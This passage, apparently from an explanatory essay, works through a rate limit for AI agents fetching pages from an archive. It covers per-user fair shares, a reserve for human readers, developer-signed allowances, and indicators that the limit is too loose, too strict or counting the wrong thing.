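requests a second, or one every 167 seconds. They normally send one every 100 seconds, so each has to slow down by 40%. An agent that needs 20 pages would take about 56 minutes instead of 33.

A full version of the limit could read as follows:

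1. All agents together may use up to 30 requests a second. If people send more than 60, the archive lowers the agents' total so that 10 remain in reserve.
2. Each user with an active agent gets an equal share of that total, up to 0.01 requests a second, no matter how many agents the user runs.
3. Retries, redirects and requests from sub-agents all count. A request that takes ten times the usual work counts as ten.
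4. Developers sign their agents' requests and divide the allowance among their users. The archive publishes the current share and includes it in every reply.
5. The archive does not block agents that keep to their share. It reviews the limit every six months and publishes the results.

If *H* is the number of requests people send each second and *N* is the number of users with active agents, each user's share is

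$$s = \min\left(0.01,\ \frac{\max(0,\ 100 - \max(60, H) - 10)}{N}\right)$$

With 3,000 users or fewer, nobody has to slow down unless people's traffic rises. The limit divides capacity in advance, unlike Shapley values and RECON, which divide harm or blame for a joint outcome.

If each user's share stayed at 0.006 requests per second as more users arrived, a total of 6,667 users would use up the reserve and fill the server. Under the formula, the share falls to 0.005 when there are 6,000 users, and the total stays at 30 requests per second. But equal shares eventually become too small to be useful. With 30,000 users, each would get one request every 1,000 seconds, and fetching 20 pages would take about five and a half hours.

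A queue would then work better. If 3,000 agents at a time worked at full speed, the first group would finish in 33 minutes and the tenth in five and a half hours. The last group would finish no later than with equal shares, and every other group would finish sooner.

**One user with many agents.** If the archive gave each agent a share, a user with 100 agents would get 100 times as much as a user with one. The second rule prevents this only if someone can tell that the agents belong to the same user. A developer can usually tell this for its own accounts. A person with accounts at three developers could still get three shares, but that is far fewer than 100.

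Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have 3,000, 1,500 and 500 users, and their allowances are 18, 9 and 3 requests a second. The archive has to watch only three totals, and each developer can divide its allowance among its users. If C sends 20 requests a second instead of 3, total demand reaches 107, but the archive can recognise C's signature and refuse the excess.

Stopping C from exaggerating its number of users is harder. If C claimed 1,500, its allowance would rise from 3 to 7.5, while A's would fall to 15 and B's to 7.5. Giving every developer the same allowance would remove the reason to lie, but would let each of C's users send six times as many requests as each of A's. An outside auditor could check the user numbers instead.

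The reserve can absorb a sudden rise in human traffic from 60 requests a second to 70, but at 75, five requests fail each second until the agents slow down. The archive's formula cuts their share to 0.003, but an agent learns this only when it next gets a reply, up to 167 seconds later. By then about 800 requests have failed. The archive could spare human readers by answering them first, but it would have to tell them apart from agents.

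When people send 90 requests a second or more, the formula leaves nothing for agents. That may be unfair to someone who relies on an agent because the website is hard for them to use. The archive could guarantee agents a minimum of, say, 5 requests a second and accept that a few more people would get errors at the busiest times. Setting the figure for people at 60 is also a choice about who comes first. If readers gradually switch from browsers to agents, the archive should move some of that capacity to agents.

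### Signs that the limit is wrong

The limit is too loose if the archive often needs its reserve on ordinary days, even though all the agents keep to their shares. Occasional use is what the reserve is for. If people's requests fail regularly, the archive should lower the agents' total or buy more capacity.

If the reserve goes unused all year, even at the busiest times, the limit is probably too strict, because agents would be waiting for capacity that nobody else was using. Another warning sign would be a fall in signed traffic and an equal rise in visits that appear to come from people, especially at night. Users may have switched to agents that hide their identity. If so, a stricter limit would make the archive's count less accurate.

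The archive may be counting the wrong thing if its server slows down while the number of requests stays the same. Suppose 5% of the agents' 30 requests a second are searches that each take as much work as ten ordinary requests. The agents then use the equivalent of 43.5 requests a second. Adding people's 60 brings the total to 103.5, which overloads the server, though a simple count would give only 90. The third rule corrects for this if the archive measures how much work each kind of request takes. Counting requests doesn't measure the burden on staff, so the archive should also record how many hours they spend answering agents' messages and dealing with complaints about the limit.
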